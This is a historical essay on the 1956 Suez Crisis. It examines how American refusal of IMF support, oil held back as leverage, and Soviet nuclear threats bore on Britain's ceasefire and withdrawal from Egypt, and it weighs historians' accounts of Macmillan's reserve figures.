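Macmillan approached the American ambassador, Winthrop Aldrich, on 16 November. Aldrich reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1956) that Macmillan was mainly worried about how to obtain Britain's money from the IMF and whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would lend against Britain's American securities. Macmillan valued the securities that day at about $900 million and assumed he could borrow two-thirds of that, or $600 million. He thought that this, with another $400 million or $500 million from the IMF, would get Britain through the difficult period ahead.

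But Macmillan did not want to go to the United States himself, because people would take the trip as a sign that the pound was in trouble. He preferred to wait until Monday the 19th, when the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, would be back from seeing Nasser. By then it might be clear that British troops could start to leave as UN troops arrived. Macmillan would accept even this withdrawal only if the UN force protected the canal and ensured a satisfactory arrangement for running it.

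So in mid-November Macmillan was still hoping for a loan and for something to show for the invasion. The State Department replied to Aldrich the next day, telling him not to go beyond the information in a circular telegram when he next saw Macmillan.

Eisenhower followed these exchanges closely. He held a conference at the White House late in the afternoon of 20 November, and the State Department sent London a top-secret telegram dated the same day. The embassy marked its reply on the 21st for "Presidential Handling", and that afternoon Eisenhower telephoned Humphrey, the treasury secretary. The US State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* includes these papers in sequence. They don't prove that Eisenhower set the financial terms himself. But Macmillan was about to appeal as a friend to Humphrey, who had spoken to the president the day before, and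 that appeal was unlikely to bypass American policy.

Macmillan sent the appeal on the 22nd. He began by reminding Humphrey that "your officials receive the weekly figures for our gold and dollar reserves" (Macmillan, 1956, National Archives transcript in *Suez and the United States*). The British public would not see November's losses until December, but the American Treasury had been watching them week by week and knew roughly how long Britain's reserves would last.

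The rest of the message appealed to shared interests. Macmillan wrote that the losses came mainly from political causes and that Britain's basic position was sound. He acknowledged a deep division over Egypt, but warned that letting these events become an economic disaster for the free world would be "a major victory for the communists" and that quick action was needed to prevent it. He did not offer to withdraw the troops. He could not get a meeting with Humphrey, so he asked Lord Harcourt, Britain's representative on the IMF board, to talk to Humphrey.

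The argument had some force, because the United States wanted a solvent Britain that could keep an army in Germany, and a collapse of the pound would have hurt a good deal of world trade. But it could only persuade Humphrey if he believed that Britain would accept the collapse rather than leave Egypt, and he seems not to have believed that. According to Boughton, he replied that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Even then, he said, a drawing of more than $561 million would be a problem, because it might start a run on the IMF itself. That sum was the most Britain could draw without applying for a stand-by arrangement.

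Britain could have tried to hold out by selling its American shares. On Macmillan's valuation, they would have covered about three months of reserve losses at November's rate. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that the government had sold only £5.4 million of dollar securities in the four months to 22 November. Even a hurried sale would have taken time to arrange and been hard to hide, and it might have frightened holders of pounds as much as a fall in the reserves. Britain could also have abandoned the pound's fixed exchange rate. The American refusal was powerful because Macmillan preferred leaving Egypt to either alternative.

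Macmillan also faced a deadline, because Britain published its reserves every month and the next announcement was due on Tuesday 4 December. He would have to admit that they had fallen below the floor. Boughton thinks Britain would have had to abandon the parity unless Macmillan could announce support at the same time. The Americans had not set this deadline, but they could increase the pressure on Britain simply by waiting.

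Britain also had difficulty finding anyone to appeal to in the last week of November. Eisenhower was on a working holiday in Georgia, and Dulles was in Florida recovering from surgery. Humphrey was away until 3 December, the day the IMF's new managing director, Per Jacobsson, was due to start work.

### The rescue on 3 December

The Cabinet gave in. It accepted the second half of the UN resolution and set 22 December as the deadline for withdrawing all the troops. Macmillan's representatives then went to see Humphrey to find out what they would get in return.

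Boughton's account of the meeting draws on a British participant. Humphrey began by repeating that the United States could not support a large IMF operation. He then abruptly dropped the objection, which astonished his visitors. He proposed that Britain draw $561 million immediately and arrange a stand-by for another $739 million, which together equaled Britain's entire quota. He said he wanted to show the world "beyond all doubt" that the pound had support.

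This was much more than Macmillan had asked for in November. He had told Aldrich that $400 million or $500 million from the Fund would do, provided he could also borrow against Britain's securities. Now he could have $1.3 billion from the Fund, and possibly a loan against the securities as well. Humphrey stopped mentioning the safety of the IMF once the troops were leaving, which makes it hard to believe that this had been his main worry in November.

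A large loan also made financial sense. A small one might have failed, because speculators could have calculated how long it would last and kept selling pounds. Jacobsson agreed, writing in his diary on 6 December that the amounts "ought to be high enough to impress the market". The size of the loan had little to do with what Britain needed to pay for imports.

On 4 December Macmillan told the Commons about both the losses and the remedies. He said Britain was approaching the IMF, but would not reveal how much it was asking for. An American agency would lend promptly against the dollar securities if he asked. The United States Treasury would also recommend that Congress change the loan agreement so that Britain could miss that year's interest payment of nearly $82 million. Dulles had mentioned this favour to Eisenhower in September. Britain's claim predated the crisis, and the two treasuries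 had been arguing about the wording for two years, but the timing of the concession suggests a link to the crisis.

Macmillan also added a shilling a gallon to the petrol tax and warned that he might raise income tax in the spring. Harold Wilson, replying for Labour, said that Macmillan should have gone to the IMF three weeks earlier, when doing so might have stopped some of the speculation. This was a fair criticism of Macmillan's handling of the pound, but three weeks earlier British troops were still in Egypt with no date for leaving, and the United States would probably have refused. Roy Jenkins, another Labour member, asked whether borrowing from the Americans while asking them to forgo their interest was the Conservatives' new attitude to the United States.

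### How the Fund got round its own rule

The IMF still had to approve the money, and the ban on financing a large and sustained outflow of capital still applied. Harcourt and Jacobsson met on 5 December to discuss it.

Harcourt admitted that the loan would finance a capital outflow. Jacobsson suggested that some of the outflow consisted of leads and lags in trade payments, and so belonged to the current account, which the Fund was allowed to support. In *Northwest of Suez*, Boughton (2000) thinks this argument was strained. He prefers Harcourt's own argument that Britain could not make the pound freely convertible for trade unless it could also defend it against capital movements. Britain was a banker for much of the world, and a banker's trade and capital accounts are hard to separate. Boughton uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to judge a country's need from its current account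 alone.

The Fund's staff then wrote openly that Britain needed the money for its capital account, and that refusing could damage the international financial system. The board approved the request on 10 December, with Egypt abstaining. A Treasury minister told the Commons that the drawing was $561.47 million and the stand-by $738.53 million (Hansard, 1956).

All these arguments had been just as good in November. The pound was already a world currency, the losses were already coming from capital movements, and a British devaluation would have done the same damage. But Britain had lacked American consent. Once it had that, the board took a week to approve its request.

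### Did Washington threaten to sell its British bonds?

In popular accounts of the crisis, Eisenhower did more than refuse to lend. He supposedly told Humphrey to prepare to sell the American government's British bonds to break the pound, or threatened Eden with such a sale.

The evidence that the United States sold sterling, or threatened to, is poor. Aldrich's telegram and Macmillan's message to Humphrey contain no such threat, though Macmillan would have had every reason to complain of one. Boughton's account of the bargaining doesn't mention one either. Kunz's figures, drawn from Bank of England and Federal Reserve documents, are the best available test of whether the Americans actually sold. The American government held £26 million in sterling at the end of 1956, only £4 million (about $11 million) less than at the end of September. By comparison, British reserves fell by $363 million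 in October and November alone.

By his own account, Macmillan told the Cabinet on 6 November that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had joined in selling pounds. Kunz says this was untrue. There was heavy selling in New York later in the month, but she points out that where a sale takes place doesn't show who the seller was.

The figures are weaker evidence against a threat than against a sale. At the end of September the Americans held about £30 million, or $84 million, so selling all of it could not have exhausted the Bank of England's reserves. But news that the American government was selling might have led everyone else to sell too, so a threat could have worked. No document yet supports the claim that the Americans made one, though someone may have done so in a conversation that left no record, and Kunz noted in 1990 that both governments were still censoring important papers.

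Part of the story may come from confusion over whose securities were at stake. Macmillan and Aldrich did discuss a large holding of securities in November 1956, but these were American securities owned by Britain, and it was Macmillan who raised the subject.

Refusing to support the pound was different from attacking it. If the Americans had sold pounds, they would have drained Britain's reserves. By refusing to lend, they left Britain with everything it had and free to sell its shares or devalue. A refusal was also much easier to reverse. Humphrey reversed his in one meeting, but he could not have undone a devaluation.

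The American position at the IMF is harder to classify because the United States was entitled to keep its own money, but the Fund's money belonged to all its members. Macmillan described Britain's share as "a contribution which stands in our name". Kunz believes that blocking an IMF loan was part of a deliberate American strategy. The United States did not have to vote against Britain, because Britain did not apply until it knew that the Americans would agree.

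## Which pressure made Britain stop?

On 6 November the British Cabinet agreed to stop fighting, and on 3 December it announced that British troops would leave Egypt. The run on the pound explains the second decision much better than the first, although many accounts use it to explain both, because by 6 November Britain had lost less than a third of the dollars it would lose that month.

### What Macmillan told the Cabinet

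The Cabinet met early in the morning of 6 November with one item listed on its agenda, "Suez Canal" (The National Archives, 1956). Macmillan told ministers, according to his memoirs and Alistair Horne's authorised biography, that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in a week, or one-eighth of what was left. At $2.80 to the pound, that was $280 million. He said that sellers, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, were dumping pounds in New York, and that the United States would block any IMF loan until Britain accepted the ceasefire.

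Kunz concluded that only the remark about the IMF was true. Officials told Macmillan the next day that the week's loss was $85 million, about 4 per cent of the reserves, which left the reserves roughly $160 million above the $2 billion floor. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, by the State Department officials Elbrick and Kalijarvi, supports her figure. It put British reserves at $2.16 billion in mid-November. That number was out of date by then, but it is almost exactly what a loss of $85 million would have left.

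Kunz believes Macmillan misled his colleagues on purpose. She rejects the idea that he mixed up dollars and pounds, because he understood money and, she thinks, would have checked such an important figure before using it. He also ran little risk of being caught. Butler had been chancellor for four years and could have questioned the number, but he had long disliked the military operation and had no reason to save it. Eden was ill and unlikely to challenge his chancellor over finance. Kunz calls Macmillan a gambler and thinks the gamble benefited both Britain and Macmillan himself, who replaced Eden as prime minister in January 1957.

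But Macmillan may have misremembered the meeting when he wrote his memoirs. The $280 million he recalled as one week's loss is almost exactly the official loss for the whole of November. Nobody could have known the monthly figure on the 6th, so he could easily have confused the two later.

Later events also point that way. On 1 December Macmillan told ministers that the reserves had ended November just below $2 billion and that the drain was worse than they had thought two days earlier, according to the British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (1956). Ministers who had heard on 6 November that $280 million was gone could have worked out then that Britain was already below the floor. On 4 December Macmillan told the Commons the month's real loss, the biggest monthly fall in five years, and members let out "low, involuntary whistles of dismay", as Time's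 *Foreign News Worse to Come* reported.

None of this proves that Macmillan gave the Cabinet the right figure. Anthony Howard's biography of Butler also says Macmillan announced a huge loss, of $270 million, but Howard may have relied on Macmillan's version. Among historians, Keith Kyle used the £100 million figure in *Suez*, while Lucas gave $85 million. By 1996 Horne was also using $85 million, in The Spectator.

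Macmillan could have made a strong case for stopping with the true figure. With losses of $85 million a week, the reserves would have reached the floor in about two weeks, and Britain could not borrow from the IMF. But a Cabinet that thought it had two weeks could have debated whether to stop, and might have let the troops go further. British and French troops held the canal only from Port Said to Qantara, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). If Kunz is right about what ministers heard, the false figure led them to believe they had no time to continue the advance.

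### The pound was in trouble by July

The run on the pound began well before the war. Klug and Smith (1999), in *Suez And Sterling, 1956*, used daily data on exchange rates and Britain's reserves to find when traders stopped believing in the $2.80 parity.

They used two kinds of exchange rate. The *spot* rate is the price of pounds for delivery now. Under the rules of the time, it could move about two cents either side of $2.80, and the Bank of England had to buy pounds if it fell to about $2.78. The *forward* rate is the price traders agree today for pounds delivered later, say in three months.

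Forward rates are useful because they reflect what traders expect. Suppose the three-month forward rate fell to $2.75. A trader who was certain that the Bank would still be paying $2.78 in three months could agree to buy pounds at $2.75, then sell them to the Bank for a profit of three cents each. If many traders were certain, their buying would push the forward rate back up. So when a forward rate stays below the lower limit, traders probably doubt that the limit will hold. The economist Lars Svensson described a test of this kind in a 1991 paper that Klug and Smith cite. The test is imperfect because exchange controls can stop people from making the trade, and traders may demand a discount for bearing the risk.

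Egypt nationalized the canal company on 26 July 1956. Klug and Smith found that the Bank of England's support for the pound at its lower limit had lost credibility as early as that month, and that Britain's reserve losses fitted the pattern of an exchange-rate crisis.

Their third finding helps explain why New York mattered so much. The Bank sold dollars to defend the official rate, but it also reacted strongly to the price of *transferable sterling*, pounds that many foreigners could pass to one another but could not officially change into dollars. Dealers in New York traded these pounds at a market price. Klug and Smith infer that the Bank wanted to make the pound fully convertible and was already defending it in both markets. Foreigners selling pounds in New York could therefore cost the Bank dollars, which would have made Macmillan's story about New York believable.

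Macmillan was worried about the reserves by late August. In a note to Eden on the 29th, in The National Archives' *Suez and the economy* (1956), he asked to postpone a campaign to educate the public about the crisis. Britain was about to announce that its reserves had fallen by more than $100 million that month. He wrote that an article in the *Daily Telegraph* repeating what he had told ministers about the economy "might be very dangerous". The government wanted to persuade voters that the canal was vital to Britain, but the same articles could lead foreigners who held pounds to sell them.

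On 7 December, The Spectator (1956) put Britain's reserve losses over the previous four months at more than $600 million, excluding the Trinidad oil sale. Less than half of that loss came in November, so the pound had been under pressure well before Israel attacked.

This makes it hard to blame Washington for starting the run on the pound. Britain had not asked the United States for anything in August and September, so it had not been refused. American policy may still have contributed, because the withdrawal of the American offer to help fund the Aswan dam led Nasser to nationalize the canal, and traders could see that Britain and the United States disagreed about what to do next. But the nationalization and the prospect of a war over the canal were reason enough to sell pounds.

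The pound was also weak for reasons unrelated to Suez. The economic historian Naef studied more than 40,000 observations of exchange rates and Bank of England trading from 1952 to 1972, and found that the Bank failed to keep the pound credible in offshore markets. If traders doubted the parity for much of that period, the events of July 1956 made that doubt urgent.

Macmillan told Humphrey on 22 November that the losses dated from Nasser's seizure of the canal and had become "much worse since our interventions in Egypt" (Macmillan). He did not accuse the Americans of causing them, but he was asking for a favour and had every reason to be polite.

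Washington had more influence over how long the run on the pound lasted than over how it started. Boughton describes Britain's reserves as "merely dripping away" before the war and under a speculative attack after it began. He finds that the crisis ended suddenly once Treasury Secretary Humphrey agreed to the IMF package on 3 December. An offer on that scale in the second week of November would probably have ended it then and saved Britain most of the reserves it lost that month. Britain and Egypt created the danger to the pound, and the United States chose not to remove it until Britain agreed to leave Egypt.

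### Other reasons for a ceasefire

By 6 November Britain had lost its public reason for fighting, which was to separate Egypt and Israel. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member, later put a question to the government that dated Egypt's agreement to a ceasefire to 2 November, on condition that the others stopped too, and Israel's to 3 November (Hansard, 1956). If his dates are right, British paratroopers landed two days after both sides had said they would stop.

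Lloyd gave a different account on 3 December. He said that "as soon as the two parties agreed to a cease-fire", Britain had also ordered its forces to stop (Hansard). That is a poor account of the order of events, but it identifies one of the real difficulties the Cabinet faced on 6 November. Ministers had said they were intervening to separate the Israeli and Egyptian armies. Once the fighting between those armies had stopped, ministers could not continue the operation without admitting that they wanted the canal.

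The United Nations had meanwhile offered Britain a way out. Lloyd told the Commons on 5 November that the General Assembly had passed three resolutions since Saturday (Hansard, 1956). One, from a group of Asian and African states, called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Another, from Canada, gave the secretary-general 48 hours to plan an international force. The first isolated Britain, but the Canadian one let Eden claim that an international force was about to take over the job he had said Britain was doing. Stopping would have been much harder for him if it had meant handing the canal back to Nasser at once.

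Canada's part also showed how badly the operation had split the Commonwealth, the association of Britain and its former colonies. On 8 November the Labour member Kenneth Younger, whose party had opposed the operation from the start, moved an amendment regretting that division and calling for a meeting of Commonwealth prime ministers (Hansard (1956)). Neither Labour nor the Commonwealth could have forced Eden to stop while his own party supported him, but they made it harder for doubtful ministers to believe the outcry would soon pass.

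Eden's illness probably affected the way the Cabinet reached its decision more than the decision itself. A healthier prime minister might have demanded to see the figures or asked for another day, but he would still have faced the same pressure from the UN General Assembly and the United States. The Soviet threats also arrived just before the meeting, though Eden wrote in his memoirs that the run on the pound was the worse danger.

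Eden's testimony deserves some caution. If he stopped the war because speculators had attacked the pound, he could present himself as the victim of outside forces. It would have been more embarrassing to write that his pretext had collapsed and his chancellor had changed sides.

Macmillan's change of mind is probably the best evidence that money mattered on 6 November. According to Lucas, he had believed that Britain could not remain a global power without defeating Nasser. Something serious must have changed for him to argue for a ceasefire, and the reserves were his responsibility. Kunz treats his warning about the reserves as central to the decision, as do the older accounts she criticizes. Kyle also gives the warning a large part in it. Boughton includes diplomatic causes too, writing that the Cabinet gave way to "relentless financial and diplomatic pressure".

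Boughton's version fits the figures better. Britain could have covered its dollar losses for at least another week, so they did not force a ceasefire that day. Fear of further losses was a strong reason to stop, but ministers already had few reasons left to continue. They also expected to give up little by stopping. Macmillan thought a ceasefire would bring American help while the troops stayed in Egypt, and ministers would have found it much harder to agree if they had known they would also have to withdraw.

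### The oil that Washington held back

On 6 November the oil shortage had not yet begun. Egypt had sunk at least eight ships in the canal, and on 3 November saboteurs in Syria had wrecked three pumping stations on the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. On the 7th Saudi Arabia banned ships from loading oil for Britain or France. But tankers that had already passed through the canal were still arriving, and Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil and at least a month's supply of refined products such as petrol.

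The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation's *The Middle East* (1956) calculated that the damage cut the flow of Middle Eastern oil to countries west of Suez, including the United States, from about 2.35 million barrels a day to 1.05 million. Some 1.5 million barrels a day had gone through the canal. Tankers could go round the Cape of Good Hope instead, but this lengthened the voyage from Aden to London from 4,400 miles to 10,400, so the same number of tankers could deliver no more than 700,000 barrels a day. The Iraqi pipeline, which had carried another 500,000, now carried nothing. Only an American-owned pipeline across Saudi Arabia, which could carry about 350,000, still worked.

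Europe could replace much of the lost oil only from the Americas, and would have to pay in dollars, which made the dollar shortage worse. British companies also lost sales of Middle Eastern oil to the rest of Europe, which normally helped Britain's balance with the European Payments Union.

Some months earlier, the American government had set up a Middle East Emergency Committee of oil company executives to organize shipments to Europe if the usual supply failed. Fifteen companies would pool their tankers and other resources, and send each cargo where it was most useful. They needed official approval first, because coordination between competitors might break American antitrust law.

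On 4 November a group of senior American officials considered whether to start the oil plan and decided to do nothing. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* (MacArthur, 1956) records their reasons. Close cooperation with Britain and France would damage the American position in Asia and Africa, and oil was "one of the best cards" for getting the two allies to behave constructively. The chairman concluded that the Americans should "play hard-to-get" and let the Europeans ask.

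The evidence of intent is unusually clear for oil, because senior officials discussed the shortage as a bargaining tool two days before the ceasefire and agreed to keep it. Historians have to infer much of the strategy on the pound from what Humphrey did and when he stopped doing it.

Eisenhower's advisers discussed Europe's oil supply again at the National Security Council on 8 November. Robert Anderson, a former deputy secretary of defence who had been working with the oil companies, estimated that Europe needed 450,000 barrels a day from Venezuela and the American Gulf Coast. Even with that oil and every available tanker going round the Cape, Europe would be 10 to 15 per cent short.

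Herbert Hoover Jr., who was acting secretary of state while Dulles was in hospital, wanted to start organizing oil shipments to Europe at once. He warned that more American oil would take another fifteen to thirty days to move and that rationing would turn Europeans against the United States. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, did not want to weaken the American bargaining position. Humphrey agreed with Wilson and opposed organizing shipments until Britain and France were complying with the United Nations.

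Eisenhower gave a different reason for waiting. He thought Egypt would be less willing to accept a ceasefire if the United States announced it was sending oil to Egypt's attackers. He also feared that angry Arab governments might stop all their oil, and the emergency plan relied on 800,000 barrels a day from the Middle East. He let companies use foreign tankers to carry oil from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast. For the main plan he set two conditions, a ceasefire in Egypt and a working UN force, and even then he agreed only to "consider" it.

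By mid-November those conditions were nearly met. The ceasefire was holding, and the first UN troops had landed on the 15th. The attorney general had reluctantly approved the pooling plan, according to The Press' *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (1956), but the plan did not start for another two weeks.

Elbrick and Kalijarvi argued against the delay. Eight Western European governments had asked for help, and they expected a shortage of at least 20 per cent that winter. Several of those governments had played no part in the attack on Egypt. Denmark had largely disapproved of it and saw no reason to go short because Washington was angry with London. The two officials warned that European armies would use up their fuel stocks and that a financial crisis in Britain would weaken NATO. Hoover read their memorandum on 22 November and made no comment.

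American officials had some reason to hesitate besides leverage. On 16 November the State Department asked its missions in the Middle East whether a joint supply effort would put Arab oil at risk, since losing that oil could have left Europe with even less. But this risk explains the caution of mid-November better than it explains why the plan started on the 30th. According to the United Nations, Lloyd had given Hammarskjöld definite proposals for withdrawal before leaving New York on the 27th.

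Washington timed the announcement deliberately. On 29 November the State Department told its ambassador in London to let Lloyd know, first thing the next morning, that it would announce the oil plan at noon Washington time. It thought the news might help Lloyd in his talks that day with Pineau, the French foreign minister (US State Department). Britain still had to persuade France to go along, and Lloyd could point to the oil plan in making the case.

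The United States could not quickly restore Europe's oil supply. American states set their own limits on oil production, and Eisenhower was reluctant to override them. In February 1957 he was still calling for more oil for Europe, which he said must not "go flat on its back", as The Harvard Crimson's *Eisenhower Asks Oil Shipments to Europe* reported. Because deliveries grew slowly, the three-week delay in November hurt Europe for longer than three weeks.

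### Why Britain agreed to leave

By late November, most of the pressures that had led the Cabinet to accept a ceasefire had eased. The fighting was over, and the Soviet Union had not carried out its threats. Eden had gone to Jamaica to rest, and Butler was running the government. The General Assembly was still demanding a withdrawal, though Britain had ignored that demand for more than three weeks. But the shortages of dollars and oil had grown worse.

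The minutes of 1 December show how closely ministers connected the financial and oil pressures with Washington. Macmillan expected to lose at least another $300 million that month, most of it in debt payments Britain already owed. He expected no real improvement unless Britain restored "normal political relations with the United States" and drew on the IMF. He also expected the oil shortage to put some people out of work. The oil companies wanted to raise their prices by threepence to fivepence a gallon, on top of the extra shilling of tax he was about to announce.

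Ministers at the same meeting then discussed how to describe the withdrawal. They wanted Lloyd's statement to end on the "successful achievement of our original objectives" and not to put too much emphasis on Britain's dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

Historians largely agree that financial pressure made Britain withdraw its troops. Kunz writes that Macmillan needed four more weeks and "a genuine run on the British reserves" to learn that the Americans had meant what they said about withdrawal. Boughton calls Britain's need for money "the perfect lever" for getting the troops out. The dates support this. Lloyd made his proposals at about the time Britain's reserves were falling below the floor, and he announced the withdrawal the day before Macmillan had to publish the reserves figure.

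The change of leadership may have made the decision easier, because Butler had never liked the operation and had not staked his career on it. But Eden's absence cannot explain why the Cabinet accepted a firm withdrawal without first securing the satisfactory arrangement for running the canal that Macmillan had wanted in mid-November. Britain got little more than an assurance of American support for the UN force.

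Washington released its help in stages as Britain moved towards withdrawal. The oil plan started on 30 November. By 1 December a message from Humphrey had made Macmillan more hopeful that Britain could skip the interest payment on its American loan. The offer of IMF money came only on 3 December, the day of Lloyd's statement. Two days earlier, ministers had still been telling their commander that he might have to suspend the withdrawal "for political or other reasons", and they planned to reconsider if Hammarskjöld rejected their terms. Once the pound depended on a loan that the Americans had just agreed to, suspending the withdrawal would have put the currency at serious risk.

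## Did Washington leave Britain and France exposed to the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union threatened Britain and France on 5 November 1956, the day their paratroopers landed in Egypt. The United States was already withholding oil from them and would soon refuse Britain dollars. But Eisenhower told his advisers that a direct Soviet attack on Britain and France would mean a major war, and a week later an American general publicly warned Moscow of this. American officials were much vaguer about what they would do for the British and French troops in Egypt.

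### The letters of 5 November

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, signed letters that day to Eden, Mollet, Ben-Gurion and Eisenhower. According to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, had dictated them. Moscow radio broadcast the three letters to the attackers at about ten in the evening Moscow time, mid-afternoon in Washington.

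In his letter to Eden, Bulganin asked what position Britain would have been in if stronger states had attacked it. He wrote that some countries need not have sent ships or aircraft but "could have used other means, such as rocket techniques" (Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956)). Britain and France would probably have called such an attack barbarous, he wrote, and he asked how their own attack on Egypt was different. In his letter to Mollet, he asked a similar question about France but referred to "modern and terrible means of destruction" instead of rockets.

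Bulganin's letter to Eden explicitly threatened the troops in Egypt but only hinted at an attack on Britain, though many accounts describe it as a threat to fire rockets at London and Paris. In the version Maloney quotes, Bulganin asks whether rockets would make the allies "call off this barbarous action", which sounds like an ultimatum. In the text that Keesing's Record of World Events printed, the rockets are part of a hypothetical comparison, although Eden could hardly have missed the hint. The open threat comes near the end, where Bulganin writes that his government is "fully determined to crush the aggressors and restore peace in the East" by force.

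Bulganin proposed an alliance to Eisenhower. He pointed out that the Soviet Union and the United States both had atomic and hydrogen weapons and strong navies. He wanted the "joint and immediate use" of their naval and air forces to stop the war, under a UN decision, and offered to start talks at once so that they could act "within the next hours" (Bulganin (1956), in *Message from Nicolas Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*). He said joint action would not threaten British or French interests. The Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, also asked for a Security Council meeting and suggested that the two powers send arms to Egypt.

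### The American answer

The White House rejected the proposal the same day. In a statement reprinted in Keesing's Record of World Events, it called joint action an "unthinkable suggestion" and the proposal an attempt to distract the world from Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing the uprising. It warned that no Soviet or other forces should enter the Middle East without a UN mandate, and that all UN members, "including the United States", would have a duty to oppose any that did. Eisenhower repeated this warning almost word for word in his reply to Bulganin on 11 November (Eisenhower, in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Bulganin*).

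The statement did not mention an attack on Britain or France, but Eisenhower discussed the possibility in private. He told a small group of officials on the 5th that the Soviet leaders were "scared and furious", that nothing was more dangerous than a dictatorship in that state of mind, and that it reminded him of Hitler's last days. The next morning he told CIA director Allen Dulles that if the Soviets attacked Britain and France directly, "we would of course be in a major war", according to the History News Network. He seems to have taken this for granted, even though he was furious with both allies.

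Some accounts have Eisenhower ordering the Pentagon to prepare for world war that week. His actual orders were more cautious. On the night of the 5th he wanted "special watchfulness" from all government agencies but declared no formal alert, according to the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room, Administration Building* (1956). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, then recommended thirteen measures. Maloney lists several of them:

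- a higher state of alert for North American air defence
- two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons in the mid-Atlantic, and two more carriers in the Pacific
- anti-submarine forces and reconnaissance submarines at sea
- an air task force at Adana in Turkey
- the tanker aircraft of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, at their forward bases

Eisenhower approved every proposed measure except moving the tanker aircraft. The bombers needed these to refuel on the way to many Soviet targets, so moving them would have looked like preparation for an attack. The Joint Chiefs told their commanders on 6 November to be especially vigilant but not to put their forces on general alert.

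These precautions are weak evidence of loyalty to Britain and France, because the United States would have wanted most of them for its own protection. The public warning of 13 November is better evidence. General Alfred Gruenther, the American about to retire as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave it with "specific White House authority", according to TIME's *Foreign Relations* (1956). He said that Soviet rockets would not destroy the West's capacity to retaliate, that retaliation would follow "as sure as day follows night", and that the Soviet Union "would be destroyed". He added that no nation would press the button if doing so meant suicide.

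The day after Gruenther spoke, the Joint Chiefs ordered Strategic Air Command to increase its readiness and send tankers to Labrador, Newfoundland and Greenland. Eisenhower had refused a similar move a week earlier. The Chiefs had cleared the order with Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, who had opposed organizing oil shipments to Europe six days before. Wilson evidently thought the United States could prepare to fight the Soviet Union while letting Britain run short of fuel until it left Egypt.

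### Was Moscow bluffing?

The Soviet Union had tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in February 1956, two years before the United States did. But American intelligence estimated the missile's range at only 800 nautical miles, so the Soviet Union would have had to move it forward into an Eastern European satellite state to hit Britain or France. In its estimate of 6 November, which Maloney summarizes, the CIA concluded that Moscow wanted to divide the Western alliance and distract attention from the satellite states, but also to avoid a general war. The CIA did not expect the Soviets to use nuclear missiles over Egypt. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Bulganin might have mentioned atomic weapons simply for dramatic effect.

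The talk of rockets was mostly empty in November 1956, but the Soviet Union could have used bombers to make a nuclear attack on Western Europe, including Britain. By Maloney's count it had at least 1,300 Tu-4 bombers, which resembled the American B-29, along with 300 Tu-16 jets and hundreds of lighter Il-28s. Not all of them could carry nuclear weapons, but the Soviets had already dropped nuclear weapons in tests from all three types. A division of Tu-16s in Ukraine was standing alert with nuclear weapons on the ground, and American intelligence did not know it. The military's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the CIA had paid too little attention to Soviet air power.

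Most historians think Khrushchev was bluffing. Fursenko and Naftali, in a history of his foreign policy that Maloney cites, argue that he had no real military options and so exploited Western fear of Soviet weapons. Zubok and Pleshakov see a longer-term plan to weaken American influence and keep Middle Eastern countries from aligning with the West. Another explanation is that the revolt in Hungary had exhausted Khrushchev and he wanted to stop his enemies from exploiting it. None of these explanations requires him to have been willing to start a war.

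The bluff still had some effect on its targets. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Secretary Dulles' Room, Walter Reed Hospital, Washington* (1956) records Eisenhower saying on 7 November that the British realized it was partly propaganda, "but nevertheless they are scared". Maloney thinks that Britain and France responded to American displeasure and would have withdrawn even without the rocket threat. British troops stayed in Egypt for weeks after the letters, which fits this view.

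Maloney also argues that the nuclear side of the crisis lasted much longer than most historians have noticed. The Soviet Union exploded a 900-kiloton bomb on 17 November. More than twenty of its aircraft, probably bombers, flew from Moscow into the high Arctic on the 19th and 20th. Soviet troops then held up American, British and French military trains on the route to Berlin. On 29 November the Americans sent 72 B-47 bombers north in Operation Road Block. Half of them carried nuclear weapons, nearly all without the cores needed for a nuclear explosion. Maloney interprets the operation as Eisenhower's answer to the Soviet flight and suggests that it helped end the crisis.

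The evidence for that is thin. Maloney admits that no available document links Eisenhower personally to the bomber force's increased readiness. The air force had asked for Canadian clearance on 8 November and was already planning to fly on the 29th or 30th, so Road Block cannot have begun as a reply to flights that had not yet happened, though it may have become a signal later. Moscow also had a simpler reason to calm down in December, since Britain and France had announced that they were leaving. American records do show that the bomber force was preparing for war with the Soviet Union during the same three weeks that Humphrey was refusing to lend to Britain.

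### Who would have protected the troops in Egypt?

The French ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, raised this problem with Robert Murphy at the State Department at a quarter past six on 5 November, within hours of the Soviet broadcast. He said that if the Soviets intervened directly against British and French troops, "NATO obligations would come into play". Murphy did not agree or disagree, but replied that the Soviets might act indirectly instead, through Syria or by sending Muslim volunteers to fight for Egypt (*Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, November 5, 1956*).

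Alphand had a weak case because the North Atlantic Treaty did not cover Egypt. Murphy could have said so, or said that the United States would help regardless. He did neither, so both governments could interpret his answer as they liked.

Two days later Eisenhower could not have given Alphand a much better answer. He told John Foster Dulles, who was in hospital, that "we have no military study of our own" about what to do if the Russians went into the Middle East. He also had no joint intelligence estimate with the British, and he wanted both as soon as possible. He still assumed that the United States would have to oppose a Soviet move, and worried that this would put it "into the Arab doghouse", according to the State Department.

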